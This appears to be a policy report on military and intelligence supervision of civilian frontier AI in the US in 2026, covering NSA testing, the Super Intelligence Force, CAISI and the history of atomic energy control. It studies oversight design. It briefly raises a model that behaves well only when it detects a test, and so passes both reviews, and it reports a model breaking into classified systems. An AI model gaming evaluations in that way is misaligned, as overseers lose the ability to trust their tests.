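# Military Control over Civilian AI Projects

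## What military supervision of civilian AI means and who carries it out

Should armed forces be able to approve or refuse the people who work on a civilian AI project and the missions it serves? In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI systems, and most of their customers are outside defence. But armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence agencies (together, national security bodies) have gained more influence over the work. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and makes the government's codes, took a key role in testing new models. In October the president put the country's intelligence chief in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Both steps brought the country closer to letting military officers refuse a hire or forbid a project, though neither gave them that power.

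### What a supervisor can approve, and how firmly

"Control" covers several powers that a government can grant separately. A supervisor may rule on the release of a new model, deciding whether the developer can sell it, share it with selected partners or publish it for anyone to download. It may rule on people, deciding whether an engineer can open certain files or whether a company can appoint a particular head of security. Or it may rule on missions, which are uses of the model such as choosing targets or searching intercepted messages.

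It is harder to define which missions a supervisor covers than which releases or people. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, described a project to make drones for both soldiers and civilians. The project aims to use AI to increase production capacity tenfold within two years. Whether a supervisor of "military missions" would have a say over that software depends on the rule's wording.

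A supervisor can have more or less power over any of these. If it has a right to be informed, it learns of a decision, ideally beforehand, but can only complain. If it has a right to advise, the company must ask for its opinion but makes the decision itself. A power to delay lets the supervisor hold up a decision for a set time, after which the company may go ahead. A veto, the only one of these powers that should be called approval authority, prevents the company from going ahead until the supervisor consents.

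In practice, these forms of supervision overlap. A delay with no end date has the same effect as a veto, and advice carries more weight when it comes from a company's biggest customer. A company may also give the government access without any legal duty to do so. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before other partners get them, and disclaims any mandatory licence. The useful test for any such arrangement is what happens when the company and the supervisor disagree and neither gives way.

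### Why defence and intelligence bodies take an interest

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers make them by using a great deal of computing power to adjust a vast set of numbers called weights. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Classification is the government's system for restricting information based on the harm its disclosure would do. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related need may see classified material, so a company whose staff lack clearances may never learn exactly why an agency objects to its model.

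The government's most pressing reason for military supervision is AI's hacking ability. In December 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, noted a joint statement from the NSA and two civilian cybersecurity offices on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. He also noted a statement in which eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz warned that AI will crack things in ways people had not considered. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and a model that could find flaws in encryption would affect both jobs.

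Weapons knowledge is another reason. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June lists the AI abilities with the greatest effect on national security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, strategic deception, and the ability to do research that produces more powerful AI.

Rivals might also steal the models, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Finally, the agencies want the models for their own use. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 5, 2026) directs them to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". The NSA's deputy director has gone further, saying the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

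These interests can conflict. An agency that fears theft has reason to delay a release and limit who can access the weights, while one that wants to use the model next month has reason to hurry. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may value a hacking tool that, as a defender, it would prefer nobody had. Having its own interests does not disqualify a national security body from supervising, but its objections and its failures to object need some outside check.

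The military can also come to depend on the companies it supervises. *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (Frazier, 2024) revived President Eisenhower's warning about "misplaced power" to criticise a Biden-era memorandum that NSPM-11 has since replaced. Frazier, a legal scholar, feared that fast-track buying would entrench the few companies able to build frontier models, leaving them unaccountable to voters. A department that cannot do without a supplier will find it hard to refuse that supplier's model on safety grounds.

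### Civilian control, and three different supervisors

Civilian control is the principle that elected leaders and their civilian appointees command the armed forces. In the United States, the president is commander in chief, a civilian secretary runs the Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025), and Congress approves the funding and writes the laws. Officers advise and carry out lawful orders. NSPM-11 describes the chain of command as running "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" down to the people who carry out a mission.

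That principle determines who commands soldiers, but not whether soldiers, or the civilians above them, may direct the staff of a private company, who are outside the chain of command. If a president ordered the Department of War to vet every engineer at an AI developer, civilian control in the narrow sense would survive, because an elected leader gave the order. But the engineers would now have a military supervisor, and whether they should have one requires a separate argument.

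The kind of body that does the supervising matters a good deal. Officers in a uniformed service are subject to military law, must obey their superiors and usually change posts every few years. They know what a system must do in the field but have much less reason to know how a two-month delay affects a commercial product. A company that disagrees with a colonel has no obvious place to appeal except higher in the same hierarchy.

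A defence ministry is a political office as well as a military one. Its senior officials may never have served in the military. Emil Michael, for example, the Department of War's chief technology officer, was formerly chief business officer of the ride-hailing company Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Such officials answer to a president, and Congress can summon them. They also buy AI, and a ministry that can hold up a company's product while negotiating a contract with that company has bargaining power that a disinterested regulator would lack.

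Intelligence agencies can draw on secret information that civilian testers could not obtain. An agency may learn from an intercepted message, for example, that a rival has recruited someone inside a laboratory. But because the evidence is secret, the person accused may never see it. The NSA is both a military and an intelligence body, since it is an intelligence agency inside the Department of War and its director is by long custom a serving general or admiral.

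### The American bodies in December 2026

The table sets out the main US bodies and the strongest power each has over private AI developers.

| Body | What kind of body it is | Its part in frontier AI | Strongest relevant power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Defence ministry under a civilian secretary | Buys and uses models | Can refuse people and uses within its own contracts |
| NSA | Intelligence agency within the Department of War | Decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models"; helps test them | Sets the category, but cannot block a release |
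| Director of National Intelligence | Civilian head of the intelligence community | Coordinates the agencies, oversees study of foreign AI, leads the Super Intelligence Force | Advises the president |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Civilian testing body in the Commerce Department | Tests models before and after release, by agreement with developers | Is informed, and advises |
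| Bureau of Industry and Security | Civilian export control office in the Commerce Department | Licenses exports of controlled chips, software and technology, including access for foreign persons inside the country | Veto over exports that need a licence |
| Department of Energy | Civilian department that also builds the country's nuclear warheads | Runs supercomputers and research laboratories | Controls its own facilities and data |

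Of the bodies discussed here, only a civilian licensing office has an outright veto over private dealings outside a government contract. But the defence and energy departments review licence applications and can escalate disagreements. National security bodies have their strongest powers over companies that have chosen to work for them.

CAISI is the natural civilian counterweight to the NSA. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre reached new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across government.

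By November 2026 the centre looked much weaker. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described a body with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the reporter that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought closer ties to the White House might bring the centre prominence and money, while critics feared that politics would influence its findings. Either way, a rule requiring "civilian review" is only useful if there are civilians to carry it out, and in late 2026 the centre had few.

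The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* described as a single AI platform drawing on federal datasets from the department's supercomputers. NSPM-11 adds national security work to that mission. The department is civilian but does military work with AI itself, so classifying projects by the department that runs them would wrongly count this work as civilian.

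### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The Force is a committee of officials, despite its military-sounding name. Under a presidential order of September 29, agencies must use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. Eastern Eye observed that the technology did not change with the label.

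Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Emil Michael of the Department of War; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Two of the four come from national security bodies, and none from the Commerce or Energy departments. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton worked in corporate law and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, before taking the intelligence post in August 2026. He is not a career intelligence officer, but his office matters too. An intelligence director ordinarily coordinates spying and briefs the president. Clayton now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology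 and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

The Force must report within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation among the report's subjects. The findings go to the president and the White House chief of staff. Susie Wiles held that post in October, and Stephen Miller took over on November 9, according to CBS News' *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026).

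Nobody has announced any enforcement power to go with the task. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed Clayton's appointment, complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", including whether it would extend to reviewing the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, which saw the charter, that industry remains the main manager of risk and that the Force recommends ways to improve the government's response under agencies' existing powers. The Force's role is therefore advisory for now, and it may continue past the 120 days or pass its functions to an agency. The reported charter lists a legal duty on AI companies to report hacks and breaches only as a question to study, and even that duty would give the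 government only a right to be informed.

The Force's leaders still have the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission can take companies to court, and Michael's department can end their contracts. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department has also set up a separate task force to coordinate its AI investigations and prosecutions and serve as its main contact with the Force. A company would therefore be unwise to judge one of the Force's requests by its formal authority alone.

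### An invented company

A fictional developer, with invented figures, illustrates the burden the different powers would impose. It has 3,000 staff, of whom 600 have access to weights or unreleased models, and 240 of those 600 are foreign nationals. It releases a new frontier model every 60 days and has one defence contract.

If a new model is ready every 60 days, a supervisor who can delay each release by 30 days could hold every model for half the time until the next one is due. If a review took longer than 60 days, the next model would be ready before the last had cleared.

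Vetting everyone with sensitive access would require 600 investigations, compared with 3,000 for the whole staff. Barring foreign nationals from access to the weights would exclude 40 per cent of the people who now work with the weights, quite possibly including some who keep the model safe.

A veto over missions could be narrow or very broad. If it applies only to the defence contract, it affects one customer. If it applies to any use that bears on national security, it could affect a bank that uses the model to look for security flaws in its own software.

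## Deciding who has the final say

A government can assign the final decision about a frontier model in four ways. It can give the decision to a national security body, as the United States did with the atomic bomb project, which the army ran during the Second World War. It can give it to a civilian agency and let the armed forces appeal to the elected leader. It can split the decision between a national security body and a civilian agency. Or it can leave the decision with the company, which then answers only to general law, such as liability, fraud and export law.

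Who has the final say matters most when people disagree. For example, an intelligence agency might think a new model is too dangerous to release, while a civilian testing body thinks it is safe enough and the company wants to sell it.

| Arrangement | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Military authority | It stays unreleased until the agency changes its mind |
| Civilian authority with a military right of appeal | The company may release it unless the president sides with the agency |
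| Joint authority | If both bodies must consent, the model stays unreleased; if both must object to stop it, the company may release it |
| Company discretion under general law | The company releases it, and the agency can complain or buy from someone else |

American releases in December 2026 mostly fall in the last row.

### The case for military authority and the case against

Supporters of military authority begin by asking who decides now. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. In *A retired general's warning*, Robert Dees (2026), a retired major general, concludes from this dispute that a few unaccountable firms hold "effective veto power" over how the country may use a decisive technology. Company executives answer to a board and investors,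 whereas generals answer to a civilian secretary, who answers to an elected president.

Agencies can also use classified information to judge which of a model's skills would most help a foreign intelligence service. They already have guarded buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff, while a young company has to acquire all three.

The oldest argument is for unity of command. When one organisation holds a dangerous technology and another must use it, each can wait for the other to act. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, told President Truman in 1948 that divided control of atomic bombs created an "unreasonable risk of mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack. Divided control of AI could create the same risk. If criminals began using a new model to break into power stations,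 a supervisor who could both halt the release and direct the defence would not have to persuade another agency first.

Opponents answer that a military reviewer's mission is too narrow for the job. The reviewer considers whether a release could help an enemy, but nobody in the chain of command is responsible for considering what a hospital or a small software firm loses while the model waits. Officers also have a personal reason to delay, because one who clears a model that later helps an attacker may lose a career, while one who holds up a useful model for six months will probably hear nothing about it.

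Secrecy makes such mistakes hard to find. In 1945, scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge atomic laboratories warned that a proposed atomic commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its own security rules could hide the decisions people wanted to criticise. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes their petition.

A national security body also has few obligations to many of the people a release affects. Foreign users of American models cannot vote for the president, and American law permits spying on them. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel telecommunications companies to help target non-Americans abroad. The agency that reads those people's messages would be poorly suited to protect their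 interest in a private and reliable assistant.

Finally, the reviewer may want to use what it reviews. At the 1948 meeting with Truman, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall treated the money already spent on atomic weapons as a reason to use them. He complained that 98 per cent of atomic spending went on weapons, and Wellerstein quotes him as saying, "Now if we aren't going to use them, that doesn't make any sense."

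Supporters can reply that Congress could order the military reviewer to weigh trade, medicine and research as well as threats. But that weakens the case for a military reviewer, because the armed forces' special contribution to balancing those interests is their knowledge of enemies, which they can pass on as advice. Supporters then say that a civilian may ignore the advice or lack the clearance to hear it. Giving a few senior civilians clearance would easily solve the second problem. The risk that civilians will ignore the advice is more serious, and it is a good reason to give the military a right of appeal.

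Dees's point about accountability is strong against companies, but it does not help to choose between a military and a civilian supervisor, since the president appoints the heads of both. Dees proposes that Washington invest in open models that the government and its allies can inspect, control and run themselves, and does not propose a military veto over commercial products. A reader could therefore accept Dees's whole complaint and still oppose giving the Pentagon any say over what Anthropic sells to a bank.

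The strongest argument for giving the military the final say is that somebody must be able to act within hours in a crisis. But companies prepare ordinary releases over weeks or months, so emergencies justify a temporary power to halt a release and give little support to a permanent requirement of military consent.

### How Congress took atomic energy away from the army

Americans had this argument once before, over atomic energy, a technology that the army already owned. On July 19, 1945, three days after the first atomic test, the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war, met to discuss a draft law that would create a commission of nine, including two army and two navy officers. The committee's notes (Interim Committee, 1945) show that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who had led wartime research, wanted only civilians. Royall, then a brigadier general and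 one of the two people who had written the draft, wanted strong military representation. He argued that the field was mostly military and that Congress would act faster if the commission reflected that. George Harrison, who chaired the meeting, suggested a compromise in which there would be a military advisory board and the president could turn the field over to the military in war or threatened emergency.

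Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in Congress on October 3. It would have placed a full-time administrator and deputy under the commission, and military officers could have held both posts in some circumstances. The National WWII Museum describes the resulting fear that soldiers would run a civilian body from day to day. May allowed one day of hearings, and most of the witnesses supported the bill.

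Many of the scientists who had built the bomb opposed the bill. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy rules would damage science, and that the weapons needed international control (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). The bill set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the objectors had tolerated military control during the war but thought it unacceptable once free exchange of research should have resumed. But Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable.

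By the end of October the four main laboratory sites had agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week. Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), he asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians", which could include former soldiers, and for the government to be the only owner and producer of the material used to make bombs.

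Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, had already introduced a rival bill. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, objected to its weak security, limited military role and civilian custody of the bombs, according to Atomic Archive. A Senate committee then voted six to one to add a military board, which Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace denounced as fascism, according to Time's *Fascim, He Says*. Time also reported that the House wanted one military member on the commission itself but backed down when the Senate refused. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had been to Washington on behalf of local scientists, called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

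The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A military officer had to head the commission's Division of Military Application, but that officer worked for the commissioners.

The secretaries of war and the navy chose the members of a Military Liaison Committee, which sat outside the commission. The commission had to consult the committee and keep it "fully informed" about bombs, materials for military research and weapons secrets. The committee decided which matters related to military applications, so the commissioners could not exclude it by calling a matter civilian. The committee in turn had to keep the commission fully informed about the armed forces' atomic work.

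If the committee thought the commission's action or inaction harmed the armed forces' responsibilities, it could take the matter to the two secretaries. If either agreed, that secretary could go to the president, whose decision was final. Officers could therefore appeal a decision but not block it, and only a civilian secretary could take their appeal to the elected president. Congress did not provide for an automatic pause during an appeal. For AI that would be a serious gap, because a successful appeal could not recall weights that a company had already published.

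The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The president could also direct it "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces, a provision that proved more important than the committee.

### Who kept the bombs

Truman gave the existing weapons to the new Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces spent the next decade getting them back. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in 1947 the country had enough fissile material for only 13 bombs, and no usable bombs. But secrecy rules kept most soldiers from seeing even an empty bomb casing, which required a clearance and a full FBI investigation.

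On July 21, 1948, with Soviet forces blockading Berlin, Forrestal formally asked Truman for custody of the whole stockpile. He cited the danger of confusion in an attack and argued that crews needed to handle a weapon before they could trust it, that the military could spread the bombs out for faster delivery, and that its experience would improve the designs. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, replied that the commission had the skill to look after the bombs and that the issue was civilian control, which only the president should settle. Truman agreed that the bomb was different from "rifles and cannon and ordinary things like that" and refused the request within two days. According to a contemporary note in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), Truman also believed that responsibility for using the bomb belonged to the president,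 and he intended to keep it.

The refusal lasted less than three years. In June 1950 Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without their nuclear cores, for training. In April 1951 he sent a small number of complete weapons to Guam under military control and, according to Wellerstein, did not consult the commission first. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, called it the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" over part of the reserve. The remark appears in a 1961 history that a White House aide passed to the national security adviser (Belk, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). In September 1952 the two sides agreed on terms for dividing custody, which are reproduced on The President and the Bomb, a documentary history site. President Eisenhower gave the military nuclear cores in 1953, and in 1956 he approved the automatic transfer of the entire stockpile in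 an emergency. By 1961 the stockpile had grown from about 1,000 weapons to about 18,000 in eight years, and the commission held less than a tenth of them.

Presidents ended civilian custody without a vote in Congress, through small orders under the delivery clause, each with a plausible reason. Wellerstein also attributes the change to rising international tension, later commissioners who fought less hard, and changes in the weapons. Early bombs had removable cores, so civilians could keep the core while soldiers kept the rest. Later designs sealed everything together. But Wellerstein cautions that engineers could have kept designing bombs for divided custody if anyone in charge had insisted, and that caution is relevant to AI too.

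The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stresses that the armed forces could hold a bomb but could not use it without the president's authority, direct or delegated. In 1957, Eisenhower made this distinction less clear by issuing directives that let commanders use the weapons in certain situations without asking first.

### What the settlement achieved, and how AI differs

For some years, the settlement sent a major military question through people with no military stake in the answer. Wellerstein suspects that treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon in the late 1940s could have been disastrous. Nobody can test that, but the 1948 meeting makes it plausible. The services unanimously asked for custody of the bombs in the middle of a crisis, and the president could refuse without leaving the bombs unattended because he had a civilian alternative.

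Civilian authority did much less to restrain the arsenal or to open up the science. The stockpile grew enormously under the commission. The Act kept harsh secrecy rules, including a possible death sentence for passing atomic secrets with intent to injure the country, and the civilian commission itself stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance in 1954. The commission also had to both promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. By the 1970s critics saw a conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies, as the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* recounts. An AI testing body that also had orders to speed up the industry would have the same conflict from the start.

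Three differences limit how much of this a drafter can copy. The first is ownership. Congress made the commission the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could make it in quantity, so when the commission refused, it was deciding about its own property. A supervisor of AI would be ruling on somebody else's product, unless the government first took over the companies in a centralised project.

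Another difference is that AI models are transferred by copying. The commission could hand out fissionable material for research in amounts too small to make a bomb, but a model's weights cannot be divided that way because anyone running the model needs the complete set. Sending bombs to Guam left the commission with fewer bombs, whereas a company that gives the Pentagon its weights still has them, and outsiders may not notice the transfer. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with its own copy controls the capability without depending on the vendor. If so, a president with the power to order delivery "from time to time" could bypass a civilian gatekeeper even more quietly than Truman and Eisenhower did.

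AI and atomic energy differ most in how they are used. In 1946 Congress could list the military aspects of atomic energy in a sentence. A frontier model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, and the same model drafts letters and marks homework. If a liaison committee for AI could decide for itself what relates to military applications, as the 1946 committee could, it could include nearly everything. That might be tolerable if the committee only had a right to be informed, but a veto that broad would amount to general control of the industry.

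### Would military approval turn civilian control upside down?

Critics of military authority sometimes say that it reverses the proper relation between soldiers and civilians, usually with two theories in mind that are about a slightly different issue.

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) treats officers as professionals whose special skill is the management of violence, and contrasts two ways of controlling them. Under "subjective" control, a civilian group gains power over the officer corps and makes it serve that group's interests. Under "objective" control, which Huntington preferred, civilians give officers autonomy in military matters, and officers stay out of politics in return. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) borrows a model from economics, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and may want different things. Elected civilians are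 the principal and the armed forces are the agent. Civilians decide how closely to monitor officers, who decide whether to "work", by doing what the civilians want, or to "shirk", which includes slanted advice and foot-dragging as well as plain disobedience. Officers are more likely to shirk when they do not expect civilians to catch and punish them.

In both books, "civilians" means the political leaders who give the orders, not private engineers, who are outside the chain of command. Constitutionally, then, military control of an AI project does not reverse civilian control as long as elected leaders can overrule the officers. The Arms Control Association similarly distinguishes the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, which has always belonged to the president, from the administration of the arsenal, which has changed over the decades.

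A real reversal is possible, though, if the law lets the NSA refuse a model that the Commerce Department has cleared. An agent would then have overruled the principal's own appointee. If the NSA's reasons are so secret that the president's staff cannot check them, a right to overrule the agency has little practical effect. The 1946 Act avoided this by sending every dispute to the president.

Both theories also support better objections than the reversal charge. On Huntington's account, a colonel who decides whether an AI office assistant may be sold is acting outside officers' expertise and entering commercial politics, where they are supposed to be neutral. On Feaver's account, civilians must monitor each new task they delegate. A president who tells the armed forces to supervise AI companies must therefore find people who can tell whether a refusal to approve a system reflects danger, excess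 caution or a wish to keep a useful tool away from others. Those people need technical skill and access to the relevant secrets. A government that had them in a civilian office could let them make the decision instead.

### Britain and China

Britain has put the technical skill in a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the AI Security Institute. When ministers renamed the institute from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they also announced that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and, on criminal misuse, with the Home Office. Defence experts can therefore contribute their knowledge of threats to the tests without running them. The institute relies on developers to share their models and cannot forbid a release, so companies still have the final say in Britain. The British case is good evidence that a civilian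 body can attract skilled staff and work closely with secret agencies, but it provides little evidence of how such a body would behave if it had a veto.

China's policy of military–civil fusion aims to move technology, people and money freely between commercial firms and the armed forces. CEPA's Rostoum calls the Chinese model one of "alignment rather than negotiation" because the law requires firms to support the state's objectives, and they cannot refuse as Anthropic did. Civilian control also has a different meaning in China, where the Communist Party commands the armed forces directly and does not face competitive elections.

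China, which American supporters of military authority tend to cite as a rival without such disputes, offers its armed forces access to commercial technology through military-civil fusion. However, its main regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration, an internet and censorship authority outside the military. A country that wanted to match China's access could write better contracts or build its own models, as Dees suggests, and leave decisions about releases to others. Rostoum leaves open whether American companies' freedom to refuse is a strategic weakness or a deliberate choice about power.

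### What a second veto does

Whether joint authority gets the best of both reviewers depends on the voting rule, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a military reviewer and a civilian reviewer each wrongly object to 10 per cent of safe releases and miss 30 per cent of dangerous ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's error makes the other's no more likely.

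Suppose two reviewers err independently, and each objects to 10 per cent of safe models and misses 30 per cent of dangerous ones. If either can stop a release, a model goes out only when both pass it. Together they block 19 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and release 9 per cent of dangerous ones (0.3 × 0.3). If both must object to stop a release, they block only 1 per cent of safe models (0.1 × 0.1) but release 51 per cent of dangerous ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

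A right of appeal falls in between. Suppose the civilian body decides, the military appeals against every cleared release it objects to, and the president decides four in five appeals correctly. Of every 100 safe models, the civilians wrongly block 10. The military appeals against the release of another 9, and the president wrongly upholds a fifth of those appeals, so about 12 are blocked in total. Of every 100 dangerous models, the civilians miss 30. The military appeals against the release of 21 of those, and the president upholds four-fifths of the appeals, so about 13 are released.

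| Rule | Safe releases blocked | Dangerous releases that get through | The same, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Either can stop a release | 19% | 9% | 21% |
| Both must object | 1% | 51% | 39% |
| Civilians decide, military may appeal | 12% | 13% | 23% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If five out of 100 releases are dangerous, moving from one reviewer to a rule under which either of two reviewers can stop a release blocks between eight and nine more safe models and catches about one more dangerous one. The change is worthwhile if releasing that dangerous model would do more harm than the needless refusals. This is clearly true of a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, but not of one that writes slightly better spam.

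In this example, the appeal stops most of the unsafe releases that two vetoes would stop, while blocking far fewer safe ones. That result depends on the president deciding correctly four times in five. A president who always sided with the military would turn the appeal into a second veto, with the two-veto rates of 19 and 9 per cent, and one who never did would leave the decision to a single civilian reviewer. The same 100 releases would also send about ten appeals to the president, most of them about safe models, so somebody would have to prepare those cases well.

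In the last column, the reviewers' errors are no longer independent. Suppose that 20 per cent of dangerous models have a flaw that neither reviewer's methods can detect, and that each reviewer independently misses enough of the rest to keep its overall miss rate at 30 per cent. When either can stop a release, the share of dangerous models that get through rises from 9 to 21 per cent. Adding the second reviewer then gives the public less than half the extra protection it would if their errors were independent, while the developer still has 19 per cent of its safe models blocked. The rule that both must object does a little better than before, since reviewers who miss the same models also catch the same ones, but it still lets through 39 per cent of dangerous models.

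Two agencies reviewing the same model are likely to share blind spots. They may run the same tests on the same copy of the model, rely on the developer's account of how it works, or hire from the same few laboratories. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass both reviews. The second reviewer is most useful when it looks for different dangers with different methods. Drafters who cannot arrange that should expect little benefit from requiring a second approval.

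## Deciding which AI systems need review and who tests them

Somebody has to decide that a model needs review before anyone can approve or refuse it. The government must choose what to measure, set a threshold, get access to the model, test it and report the result. Whoever controls the first two steps strongly influences the rest, because nobody reviews a model that falls below the threshold.

Section 3 of the White House's June 2, 2026 executive order covers which AI systems need review and who tests them, but only for the danger of hacking, and it gives the NSA the largest role.

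### Choosing what to measure

The order requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that defends government networks, to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They must consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. An earlier draft of the order did not mention NIST, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

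A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To measure hacking ability, testers might give a model a program with a flaw and record whether the model finds the flaw, writes code to exploit it, and uses that code to take over a second machine. The agencies have a legitimate reason to keep their tasks secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model on them, even by accident, and the score would then measure memory instead of skill.

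The score also depends on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt, a tester who allows 20 attempts has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real attackers can make many attempts and need only one to work, so a benchmark should fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computing power the model gets. Otherwise two agencies could test the same model correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

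Hacking is a sensible place to begin. Senator Warner said in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described how Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours" (Defense One (2026)). This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but it explains the hurry to review AI systems.

A hacking test will miss other dangers, though. Scale AI, a data company, worked with CAISI to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best got about two-thirds right. The models often flagged a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. DualChem cannot show how far a novice would get in a real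 laboratory. But a model that is good at chemistry and poor at hacking could fall outside the NSA's category.

A hacking score is also a poor measure of whether an AI agent properly carries out long tasks without supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. In the same report, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, complained that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

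According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Semafor's *View*, citing Politico, reports that the programme covers only the top products of American developers. A voluntary preview would be hard to arrange with a Chinese company, and a model that is already public can't be previewed before release, but criminals can still use these models. CAISI partly fills this gap, since it evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (NIST).

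### Setting the threshold

The NSA director decides what counts as a covered frontier model. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and other representatives of the Department of War. The NSA director does not have to consult the commerce secretary or NIST, though both have a say in building the benchmark. Those consulted can only advise, so if they disagree, the NSA director's decision stands unless a superior intervenes.

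The same official therefore sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside is assigned to catch errors. It proposes having federally funded research centres do the checking. These are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long contracts, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. But the four centres that the paper names all work for the Department of War, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They could find technical mistakes, but they would struggle to contradict their main customer.

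Because the threshold is secret, it is hard for companies to plan for. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when the government sets a standard.

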